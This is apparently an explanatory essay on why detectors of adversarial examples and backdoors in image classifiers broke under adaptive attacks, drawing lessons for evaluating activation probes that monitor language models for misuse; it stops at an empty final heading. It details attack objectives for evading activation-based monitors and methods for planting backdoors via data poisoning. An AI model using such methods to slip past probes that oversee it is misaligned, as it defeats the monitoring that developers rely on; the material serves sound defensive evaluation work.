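# What broken detectors of adversarial examples and backdoors teach about testing activation probes on language models

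## How detectors read a network's activations, and how they can be attacked

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a neural network computes on its way to an answer and turns them into a score for some property of the input, such as harmful intent. Companies that run large language models use such probes to watch for misuse. Google DeepMind, for instance, has put probes that look for cyber-attack requests into the public versions of its Gemini models, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Companies use probes mostly because they add little cost. The language model computes its internal numbers anyway, so the only extra expense is the probe, whereas a second language model that reads every conversation could double the cost.

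Between 2017 and 2023, researchers working on image classifiers proposed many detectors that read a network's internals to spot manipulated images or training data. Most of these detectors caught the attacks their designers tried, but most failed against attacks designed to evade them. This section introduces the vocabulary and arithmetic needed to understand why they failed and to judge how far probes on language models share the problem.

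### Activations and probes

Take a network that recognises handwritten digits. The one that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) use in *BadNets* takes in an image of 28 by 28 pixels and puts out ten probabilities, one for each digit. Between input and output lie the hidden layers. Each unit, or neuron, in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In symbols, layer i computes

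aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where a₀ is the image itself, wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and constants the network learned in training, and φ is the non-linear function. The numbers in aᵢ are the activations of layer i, also known as its latent representation. The last hidden layer of the digit network has 512 of them, so at that layer every image is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and the final step of the network only has to sort regions of that space into ten digits.

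Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe as a measuring instrument in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a separate linear classifier to predict an image's label from the activations of one layer, without changing the network itself. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probe's error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers, which means that a weighted sum of the activations could predict the label more accurately in deeper layers.

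A detector adds a threshold to a probe. Suppose an input gives a layer's three activations the values 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0. A probe with weights 1, −2 and 0.5 computes 2.0 − 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the threshold is 1.0, the detector flags the input. Training sets the weights so that known bad examples tend to score high and known good ones low.

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own set of activations. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues describe computes a weighted sum of each token's activations and averages those sums over all the tokens. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI, 2026) presents a newer, more complex probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters. It also computes a score from activations, but it keeps a memory of the conversation so far and raises an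 alert at the first token whose score exceeds a threshold.

All these weights come from previously collected examples. If a probe does well on new examples of the same kind, the good and bad inputs in that collection have separable activations. Researchers use the term "latent separability" for the assumption that clean and poisoned data form distinct groups in activation space. High accuracy is much weaker evidence of how the probe will perform when someone deliberately tries to change the activations.

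### Three ways to attack a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The paper takes a photograph that a network labels "panda" with 57.7% confidence and adds a faint pattern, about as strong as the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can record. The network labels the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

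Their explanation is that small changes add up. Suppose a weighted sum runs over n inputs, the weights have average size m, and the attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction helps. The sum then moves by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so with weights of average size 0.01 and shifts of 0.007, the sum moves by more than 10. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. A linear probe is also a weighted sum, often over thousands of activations, so the same arithmetic applies. However, the attacker can change the activations only indirectly, through the input.

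A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Gu and colleagues built one into a detector of American road signs by adding falsely labelled training images of signs with a yellow square on them, about the size of a Post-it note. The network scored 89.3% on clean images, against 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor, so a buyer who checked its accuracy would not have noticed the attack. But it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker intended. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

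They also examined the network's activations and found, in one of the late layers, groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. A finding like this could encourage people to look for backdoors in the activations. Two detectors from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, depend on a similar difference between the activations of poisoned and clean inputs.

Data poisoning means planting a backdoor or other fault by altering part of the training data. Gu and colleagues used it to install their trigger, but poisoning can work without any trigger at all. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, with a classifier that tells dogs from fish. Say the attacker wants the classifier to call one particular photo of a fish a dog. The attacker takes a photo of a dog and alters it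 so slightly that any honest person would still label it "dog", while its activations near the end of the network almost coincide with those of the fish. Formally, the attacker looks for an image x that makes

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

as small as possible. Here f gives the activations, t is the fish, b is the original dog photo, and β sets how much the result has to look like that dog. A classifier trained on this picture learns to call that spot in activation space "dog", and the untouched fish photo sits in the same spot.

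One poisoned picture was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. But the setting favoured the attacker. Only the final layer was retrained, and with 2,048 adjustable weights and about 1,800 training pictures, it could hardly avoid fitting the poison. When every layer of a different network was trained, the attack needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

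An attacker who drives the first term of the formula to zero has produced two inputs that no detector reading that layer can tell apart. Latent indistinguishability is the corresponding condition for whole populations of inputs, in which bad and good inputs have nearly the same distribution of activations.

### How many alarms are real

Two numbers describe a detector at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of bad inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good inputs it flags. Neither means much alone; for example, a detector that flags every input has a true positive rate of 100%, but its false positive rate is also 100%.

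Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is bad, and that a detector catches 90% of bad inputs with a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million inputs, 100 are bad and 999,900 are good. The detector raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. In general, if p is the share of inputs that are bad,

share of alarms that are real = (p × true positive rate) / (p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

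The table varies the two rates while the harm stays equally rare.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Real alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends much more on the false positive rate than on how many attacks the detector catches. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated this with a hypothetical small office network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from break-ins. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.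 Axelsson thought that a security officer who mostly saw false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

This problem can be easy to miss in testing, because test sets often contain as many bad inputs as good ones. On 100 of each, the detector above would raise 90 correct alarms and 1 false one, so it would look very accurate. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that screens text for harm, makes this point and recalculates its results for traffic where only 1%, 5% or 10% of messages are harmful.

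Developers of language-model probes take false alarms seriously. When Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold, they count errors on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Alfano and colleagues set theirs by the share of whole sessions flagged, since one false alert can interrupt an innocent session, and a long session offers many chances for one. Because harm is rare, developers set the threshold higher, which helps attackers: a bad input can look somewhat suspicious and still get through if it scores below the threshold.

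### What the attacker knows and what the attacker controls

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, controls and wants. Work on detectors has largely used the three levels of attacker knowledge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), which broke ten detectors of manipulated images. An attacker with zero knowledge attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. An attacker with perfect knowledge also has the detector's parameters.

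An attacker with limited knowledge of the detector can train a substitute on similar data, find an input that fools it, and try the same input on the real detector. This often works because adversarial examples made for one network tend to fool others.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) accept that a defender can keep some details secret, but they say a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm, and send it queries.

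The three attacks above differ mainly in what the attacker controls. Whoever altered the panda controlled one input to a finished network. The poisoner of the dog-and-fish classifier controlled a small part of the training data and did not choose the labels. Such an attacker could leave pictures on the web and wait for someone's data-collection program to pick them up. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the whole training run, as an outside firm does when a customer pays it to train a model. That attacker may change the data, the labels and the training settings, or set the weights by hand. The customer controls only the choice of architecture and a private set of test images.

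An attacker's knowledge and control can come in almost any combination. The attacker in Shafahi and colleagues' poisoning study knew the network's parameters but none of its training data. A dishonest training firm may control everything about a model but know nothing about the detector its customer will later run. The attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) therefore lists capabilities and knowledge under separate headings.

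The distinction matters especially for activation detectors. An attacker who controls only the input has to find one whose activations the detector classifies as benign in a fixed network, while an attacker who controls training can change the network until malicious inputs produce such activations. A detector might work well against the first attacker and be useless against the second, so a claim that it "works" is hard to interpret unless the threat model is specified.

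### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is made without regard to the detector under test, so every zero-knowledge attack is static. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one "constructed after a defense has been completely specified", by an adversary who exploits knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. If the designers see the attack and repair their detector, the old attack is static with respect to the repaired version, and someone has to construct a new adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues liken a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data.

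An adaptive attacker working with images typically writes a single objective that rewards staying close to the original picture, getting the wrong label, and keeping the detector's score below its threshold, then runs an optimiser to find a picture that does all three. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious formula for this objective often made a detector seem much stronger than it was. A successful attack therefore proves that the detector can be beaten, while a failed one may only mean that the testers chose a poor objective or stopped too soon.

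A static test is also easy to mistake for an adaptive one. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on successful attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that adjusts its approach to its target. But the target was Reflection AI's language model without the probe, and Shade never got feedback from the probe, so the test was static for the probe even though the attacks adapted to the model. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the result as a measure of how many recorded attacks the probe intercepts.

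Static tests can still be worth running, and a detector that fails one is in serious trouble. But they can't show why a detector succeeds, because it may be measuring something that past attacks happened to have rather than something every attack must have. Carlini and Wagner wanted to know which properties are intrinsic to adversarial examples and which appear only because of the attack techniques people use. The same question applies to the stop sign with the Post-it. For the backdoor to work, the network has to treat that sign differently from other stop signs, but it does not obviously have to treat it differently from a genuine speed-limit sign. The neurons that responded only to the trigger may simply be what ordinary training produces when the attacker doesn't try to hide the backdoor.

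## The ten detectors of adversarial images tested in 2017

By 2017, researchers had tried many ways of making neural networks classify adversarial images correctly, with little success. Some turned to detecting and rejecting such images, which looked easier. Carlini and Wagner attacked all ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detection. They could not get the original code for seven of the detectors, so they rebuilt those from their descriptions.

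The tests used two standard collections of small images. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits. CIFAR-10, or CIFAR for short, contains 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes, and is much harder to classify.

Most of the seven papers had relied on weak attacks. A common one was the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that made a classifier label the panda a gibbon. Another, JSMA, changes a few pixels at a time. Carlini and Wagner's own attack adjusts an image over many small steps and usually needs a much smaller change. They first ran it as a stronger static attack, which ignores the detector, and then adapted it to each detector that withstood it.

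They measured the size of a change as distortion, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Their attack needed an average distortion of 2.05 on an unprotected MNIST network. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 7% of the range from black to white. On one unprotected CIFAR network it needed only 0.169, equivalent to about 0.3% per pixel, less than the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. A good detector should either catch the altered images or force the attacker to distort them so much that people notice.

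### The attacker's objective

In its general form, an adaptive attack looks for an image x′ that makes

‖x′ − x‖² + c × (ℓ_classifier(x′) + ℓ_detector(x′))

as small as possible, where x is the original image. The first term is the squared distortion. The second, ℓ_classifier, falls as the network comes closer to giving the label the attacker wants. The third, ℓ_detector, falls as the detector's suspicion does, and the attacker can set it to stop mattering once the image passes. A static attack leaves the third term out.

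The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the picture hardly changes and keeps its correct label, and if it is too large, distortion has little effect on the optimisation and the result is obviously fake. Carlini and Wagner search for a good value automatically, but one exists only if the two terms change at roughly comparable rates throughout the optimisation. They therefore compute ℓ_classifier from the network's raw scores, called logits, rather than from the probabilities derived from them.

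When the detector is itself a neural network, Carlini and Wagner combine it with the classifier and treat "adversarial" as one more label, so a digit classifier has eleven labels instead of ten. They scale the detector's score so that the eleventh label scores highest exactly when the detector would flag the image. They then run their ordinary attack on the combined network, aiming for a wrong digit. An image that the combined network labels as a wrong digit has fooled both the classifier and the detector.

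### Detectors that read hidden layers

Of the ten detectors, the one in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) is the most similar to today's activation probes. The researchers froze the weights of a trained 32-layer CIFAR classifier, attached a small second network to one of its middle layers, and trained that network on equal numbers of original and altered images. The detector was more than 90% accurate against every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 10%, even though people could not see the alterations.

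Metzen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which few of the other papers did seriously. Their attacker maximised a weighted mix of the classifier's error and the detector's error. With the right weights, the detector did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, while the classifier got fewer than 30% of the images right. They then trained a second version of the detector against this attacker, generating fresh attacks throughout training, and its accuracy stayed above 70%.

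Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the ordinary version and confirmed that it caught 99% of simple attacks. They then tried a stronger static attack, in which the attacker doesn't know the detector exists. The best copy they could train caught 81% of these attacks and wrongly flagged 28% of clean inputs. If 1 input in 10,000 is adversarial, that detector catches 81 attacks per million inputs and raises about 280,000 false alarms, which makes it useless in practice.

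The adaptive attack then defeated it completely. The average distortion rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked identical to the originals. The attack also worked without access to the detector's parameters. In a test on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner trained two detectors on separate halves of the data and attacked one of them. The resulting images fooled the second detector 84% of the time, or 98% if the attacker accepted 28% more distortion.

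The hardened version might still resist attack, because Carlini and Wagner describe training their copy on a fixed set of adversarial images, not on attacks that kept adapting to it. But the only adaptive attack the hardened version is known to have withstood is of the same type as the one used in its training.

In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the activations of a late layer in a network that classifies photographs. PCA ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. Along the last few hundred directions, where ordinary images hardly differ from each other, some adversarial images lay five or ten standard deviations from the average. A classifier based on these directions separated adversarial images from ordinary ones with more than 99% accuracy.

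Li and Li then abandoned this approach. They realised that because the last directions barely affect which label the network chooses, an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the traces without making the attack fail. This is a good argument against any detector that depends on activations the attacker doesn't need.

Li and Li used a chain of simple linear classifiers, one for each of several hidden layers. Each classifier took summary statistics of its layer's activations as input, such as the extremes, the percentiles and the average size of the PCA coefficients. On photographs altered by an older optimisation attack, the chain reached 83.4% accuracy on one network and 90.7% on another. Li and Li expected the chain to be hard to attack, because some of the statistics lack the smooth slopes that an optimiser follows.

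Carlini and Wagner did not need those slopes. They trained the first classifier in the chain on images from their own static attack, so it had seen the kind of image it had to catch. Even so, its true and false positive rates were 62% and 37% on MNIST, and 56% and 40% on CIFAR. For the whole chain, they report false positive rates of 92% and 98%. These two figures are hard to interpret because the two papers describe opposite rules for the chain. In Li and Li's description, the chain accepts an image as soon as one stage classifies it as normal, while in Carlini and Wagner's, it rejects an image as soon as one stage flags it. But a chain of such weak classifiers was unlikely to work under either rule. Carlini and Wagner did not repeat the test on the larger photographs that Li and Li had used, though they cite earlier evidence that classifiers of such photographs are even easier to attack.

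Kernel density estimation, from Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measures how typical an image's activations are of the label the network has given it. For an image x with predicted label t, the score is

density(x) = (1/n) × Σ exp(−‖f(x) − f(s)‖² / σ²)

Here f gives the activations of the last hidden layer, the sum runs over the n training images s with label t, and σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. An image scores high if its activations are close to those of many of these training images and near zero if they are far from all of them. The detector flags images with low scores. Feinman and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial image leaves the region of its true class and moves towards the region of the wrong class without reaching it.

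Their own tests, which used several attacks, supported this. One was a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that alters only a few pixels, and on CIFAR it lowered the density of 92.4% of the images. But when Carlini and Wagner ran the version that minimises total distortion, against a different CIFAR network, 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals. Most of them therefore looked more normal than the real photographs by this measure, and no choice of threshold could make the detector work.

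The two results show how much a detector's performance can depend on the choice of attack. Feinman and colleagues had not limited themselves to weak attacks, and one of the attacks they used came from the researchers who later broke the detector. The density may rise because the network uses its last hidden layer to choose a label. An attack that produces the wrong label may well have to move the activations in that layer towards those of ordinary images with that label, which would raise the density score.

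On MNIST, kernel density did catch the stronger static attack. For the adaptive attack, Carlini and Wagner set the detector term to reach zero once the altered digit had a higher density than half of the training images. The attack worked, but the average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing that the digits look odd. An attacker who had only 5% of the training data, none of it shared with the defender, succeeded with the same distortion. Carlini and Wagner think the method did better on MNIST because it resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier, and earlier work had found that a similar type of classifier resists adversarial digits fairly well. Someone who tested kernel density only on digits would have greatly overestimated how well it works.

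### Dropout, and the first attack that failed

Feinman and colleagues proposed a second detector, and it held up best of the ten. It uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. The detector keeps dropout on after training, so each run uses a slightly different network. The hope is that a genuine image gets the same answer each time, while an adversarial image gets varying answers because its wrong label depends on a delicate arrangement of pixels.

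The detector runs an image through the network L times and computes

U(x) = (1/L) × Σ ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) × Σ F_r(x)‖²

where F_r(x) is the list of probabilities from run r. This is the total variance of the probabilities. Suppose there are two labels and two runs. If both runs give (1, 0), then U = 1 − 1 = 0. If one gives (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and U = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The detector flags images with a high U.

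In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, the detector caught 96% of weak attacks with a false positive rate below 1%. Their stronger static attack lowered the detection rate to 75% on MNIST. On CIFAR, the detector still caught 95% of the stronger attacks, while most of the other detectors failed.

For the adaptive attack, they first treated "adversarial" as an extra label, the shortcut that had beaten the detector networks, but the detector still caught 60% of the images.

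They traced the problem to their objective. U depends on probabilities, which respond very unevenly to changes in the raw scores behind them. With two labels, if the raw scores are tied, raising one of them by 1 moves its probability from 50% to about 73%. If that score already leads by 9, the same increase moves the probability by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. U is therefore very steep in some places and almost flat in others, so when an optimiser follows its slope, no single value of c can balance U against the other terms.

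So they stopped trying to reduce U directly. They drew several fixed versions of the network, each with a different random selection of units switched off, and searched for one image to which every version would give the same wrong label. The new objective adds up the ordinary classifier terms of all the versions, each computed from raw scores:

ℓ(x′) = ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′)

If enough versions agree, a new random version will almost certainly agree too, so U will be small even though the objective doesn't include it. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

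Nothing about the detector changed between the two attempts, so the 60% had measured a weakness of the attack.

Still, dropout forced the attacker to distort images more. The average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, which is close to noticeable, and about fivefold on CIFAR, to 1.1. The CIFAR images still looked normal because the original distortion was so low. Carlini and Wagner explain the increase by comparing the attack to fooling a network whose parameters the attacker can't see. An image that fools many random versions of a network has to be robust in much the same way as one that fools an unknown network, and on CIFAR, fooling an unknown network takes about four times the usual distortion. Dropout therefore took away much of the benefit of knowing the network's parameters. Carlini and Wagner call it the only defence in the study that they did not completely break, and they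 considered randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

Feinman and colleagues' own results had contained a warning sign. One of their attacks, which was not designed to evade detection, kept altering an image after the network had changed its label. On CIFAR, only 4% of the images it produced had a higher U than the originals, so the network was usually more certain about the altered image than about the original. Feinman and colleagues dealt with this by pairing U with kernel density, which fell in 98.8% of these cases.

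### Border pixels and other detectors that read the image

The other detectors examined the pixels or how the network processes them. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes the most instructive of these. This detector applies PCA directly to the image, rescales each component by how much it normally varies, and measures the spread of the values along the last components. On MNIST it separated clean from adversarial digits perfectly. Every digit altered by the fast gradient sign method lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average of the clean ones.

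A number like that should raise suspicion, and Carlini and Wagner traced it to the blank borders of MNIST images. MNIST's makers placed each digit in the middle of a slightly larger blank square, so the pixels around the border are almost always exactly zero. The last PCA components consist mostly of these pixels, and the last 74 of the 784 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. The usual attacks change every part of an image a little, including the border. Dividing even a tiny change there by a normal variation of almost zero gives an enormous number.

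The detector relied on a quirk of MNIST, whose images have blank borders. The usual attacks change the border, but an attacker can fool a network without changing it. CIFAR photographs have no blank border, and on them Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between the components of original and adversarial images. On MNIST, they evaded the detector by changing only the leading components.

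Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried an adaptive attack too, adding a penalty to keep the spread of the last components within the normal range. Their search found no adversarial digits, and it failed for 92% of the CIFAR images. They took this as a sign that the detector would be hard to evade. But once someone understood what the detector was measuring, it was easy to evade by leaving the edges of the image unchanged.

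Two of the detectors were networks trained to recognise adversarial images from their pixels. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained a separate classifier, and Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, added an extra "outlier" label to the original network. Both detected nearly all weak attacks on MNIST. After training on examples of Carlini and Wagner's static attack on MNIST, they detected 98% and 98.5% of its images. The adaptive attack evaded both every time, with average distortions of 2.31 and 2.26, only slightly above the usual 2.05.

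Gong and colleagues had already found that their detector generalised poorly. After training on CIFAR images altered at one strength, it caught 99.97% of new images altered in the same way, but only 0.3% when the alterations were a third as strong. It also failed when they switched attack methods. Yet they concluded that it was robust to an attacker who targets it, because it still flagged every adversarial image after they applied the fast gradient sign method again, this time against the detector. When they applied this second attack to clean images, the detector flagged nearly all of those too. Perhaps it had learned to recognise the texture that the method leaves, in which case using the method again could hardly help the attacker.

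Grosse and colleagues argued that adversarial images must come from a different distribution than the training data, because otherwise the network would classify them correctly. They also argued that a statistical test with enough examples will find any difference between two distributions. They used maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two whole sets of images, and 50 adversarial digits from the fast gradient sign method were enough to reveal the difference. With Carlini and Wagner's static attack, 100 digits were not enough, and on CIFAR even the entire test set of 10,000 images was not enough. Some difference may exist, but that doesn't help a defender whose test can't find it in a realistic amount of data. Grosse and colleagues later added a footnote to their paper acknowledging that optimisation-based attacks defeat their approach.

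Two of the ten were not strictly detectors, because they altered the image before classifying it. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal discarded all but the leading PCA components of each digit. Keeping 25 of the 784 components nearly tripled the distortion an attacker needed to fool the same network, but an undefended convolutional network, the standard design for images, was more accurate and harder to fool. Li and Li's second proposal was to blur the image slightly, which undid 80% of the static attacks that only just changed the label. Blurring acts as one extra layer at the front of the network, and when Carlini and Wagner included that layer in their calculation, the attack needed no more distortion than before.

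The table gives the results of the two tests for all ten. "Caught" means the true positive rate.

| Defence | Stronger static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Detector network on a middle layer | CIFAR: 81% caught, 28% false positives | Succeeded with 34% more distortion |
| PCA of hidden layers | MNIST: 62% caught, 37% false positives; CIFAR: 56% and 40% (first stage) | Not needed |
| Kernel density, last hidden layer | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR | MNIST: succeeded with 86% more distortion |
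| Dropout | MNIST: 75% caught; CIFAR: 95% | 98% success; 80% more distortion on MNIST, about five times as much on CIFAR |
| Separate classifier on pixels | MNIST: 98% caught | 100% success with 13% more distortion |
| Extra "outlier" label | MNIST: 98.5% caught | 100% success with 10% more distortion |
| PCA of the image | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR | Succeeded on MNIST |
| Statistical test on sets of images | Failed on both | Not needed |
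| Leading PCA components only | Not reported | MNIST: easier to fool than an ordinary network |
| Blurring | MNIST: undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | No extra distortion |

According to Carlini and Wagner, the static attack alone showed that six of the ten detectors were much less effective than people had believed. The original tests of those six overstated their performance even against attackers who didn't know about the detector. The adaptive attacks matter most for the other four, especially dropout, which scored well against the static attack on both datasets.

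### Combining weak detectors

Hendrycks and Gimpel expected that attackers might find ways around each of their detectors, so they suggested using several at once. An image that had to pass many detectors together might need such large changes that it would no longer work as an attack. The idea resembles the layered defences common in computer security. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, including Carlini, 2017) tested it on three combinations of defences, against an attacker who knew everything about the network and the defences.

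Xu, Evans and Qi designed the first combination, feature squeezing. It runs the classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer shades of colour, and on a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. The designers chose the two treatments to complement each other, since removing shades erases small changes to many pixels and smoothing erases large changes to a few. On weak static attacks it was 99.74% accurate. He et al. drew 100 test images from each dataset, kept the ones the network classified correctly, and turned every one of them into an adversarial image that escaped detection. The table shows the average distortion they needed.

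| | MNIST | CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer shades only | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing only | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, with comparison | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, fooling the combination took 23% more distortion than fooling its stronger component alone. On CIFAR it took less, which is odd because an image that passes the combined test must get similar probabilities with and without the full range of shades, so it will usually fool the version with fewer shades too. The attack behind the 0.945 was therefore probably not the best possible. Distortion figures like these are upper limits on what an attacker needs, because a better attack could lower any of them. The successful adversarial images on CIFAR also had an average suspicion score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the genuine photographs, so they scored as more normal than the real images, as they had with kernel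 density.

The second combination, by Abbasi and Gagné, consists of one general digit classifier and a group of specialists, each trained on only some of the digits. An attack that fools the generalist should make the specialists disagree, and the system treats disagreement as a warning. Warren He and colleagues found adversarial versions of every test digit on which the generalist and all the relevant specialists agreed. The average distortion was 2.50, which is 81% more than was needed to fool a single classifier. This modest gain may be overstated, because the attacks on the specialists had to produce a randomly chosen label, whereas the figure for the single classifier appears to come from attacks that could produce any wrong label, an easier goal.

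For the third, He and colleagues combined three detectors that weren't designed to work together: Gong and colleagues' classifier on pixels, Metzen and colleagues' network on a middle layer, and Feinman and colleagues' kernel density on the last hidden layer. The system flagged an image if any of the three did. To attack it, they used the extra-label shortcut again, replacing the single detector's score with the highest of the three scores. On CIFAR the average distortion rose about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18, but people still couldn't see it.

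He and colleagues suspected that the detectors shared weaknesses, so they made adversarial images against each one and tried them on the other two. Images made to fool the pixel classifier also fooled the middle-layer network 43% of the time, and the reverse happened 51% of the time. Both kinds fooled kernel density more than 90% of the time, but this is weak evidence of shared weaknesses, since kernel density hardly worked on CIFAR anyway. Images made against kernel density fooled the other two only about 20% of the time.

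There was some overlap, but it was far from complete, so an attacker who beat one detector would often have been caught by another. The attack on the whole group optimised against all three at once, and many images very close to the originals fooled all of them.

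## The noise test that failed when attackers matched a benign image

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) presented another detector that, like the dropout detector, relies on randomness. It adds random noise to an image and measures how the network's class scores change. In the paper's own tests, it caught 71.4% of the images made by an attacker who knew how it worked. By 2020, two other groups had found attacks that it almost never caught.

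### How noise exposes an adversarial image

Write z(x)_i for the class score, or logit, that image x gets for label i, and y for the label with the highest score. The lead of y over i is z(x)_y − z(x)_i. For every other label i, the detector computes how much this lead shrinks on average when it adds random noise δ to the image:

Δ(x) = average over δ of [(z(x)_y − z(x)_i) − (z(x + δ)_y − z(x + δ)_i)]

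The test flags the image if Δ(x) exceeds a threshold for any i. Each pair of labels has its own threshold, and the full version first rescales Δ(x) by its mean and spread on clean images.

Roth and colleagues reasoned that ordinary training makes the scores of genuine photographs fairly stable under noise. An adversarial change is tuned to the exact pixels of one image, so noise should undo part of it and move the scores back towards the true label. When they mapped the network's predictions around adversarial images, they found that the wrong label occupied a narrow cone surrounded by the true label. Noise did not usually restore the right answer, so they measured the shift in the scores and not just the final label.

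Their standard attack was projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps to raise the classifier's error while keeping every pixel close to its original value. On CIFAR, a pixel could change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. With their best network, the detector caught 99.1% of these images and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean ones. It did equally well on five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The biggest shift usually points to the true label, so Roth and colleagues could also use it to correct the network's mistakes. This raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR images from 2.6% to 92.7%.

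### Two ways to fail the test

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, rearranged the formula into two parts:

Δ(x) = s₁ + s₂

s₁ = average over δ of [z(x + δ)_i − z(x + δ)_y]

s₂ = z(x)_y − z(x)_i

The first part, s₁, is the average lead under noise with its sign reversed, and it becomes positive if noise tends to make the network prefer label i. The second, s₂, is the lead without noise, so it measures the network's confidence. The two nearly cancel for a genuine photograph. An image can therefore fail the test because it is too sensitive to noise or because the network is too confident about it.

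The table shows this with made-up scores and a threshold of 3.

| Image | Lead without noise (s₂) | Average lead with noise | s₁ | Δ(x) | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph | 10 | 9 | −9 | 1 | No |
| Projected gradient descent | 30 | 12 | −12 | 18 | Yes |
| Smallest-change attack | 0.5 | −5 | 5 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Projected gradient descent, averaged over noise | 30 | 24 | −24 | 6 | Yes |

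Projected gradient descent pushes the wrong label's lead as high as it can, so s₂ is far above normal. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that flips the label, so its images end up just past the point where the flip happens. These images have a tiny s₂, but a little noise pushes them back to the true label, so their s₁ is large.

For their own adaptive test, Roth and colleagues used the attack in the last row, which averages the attacker's objective over many noisy copies of the image so that the wrong label persists under noise. The attack lowered detection on their best network from 99.1% to 71.4%, with a false positive rate of 4.5%. In the made-up example, the average lead under noise doubles from 12 to 24, but the lead without noise is still 30 and the detector still flags the image.

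### Copying the scores of a genuine photograph

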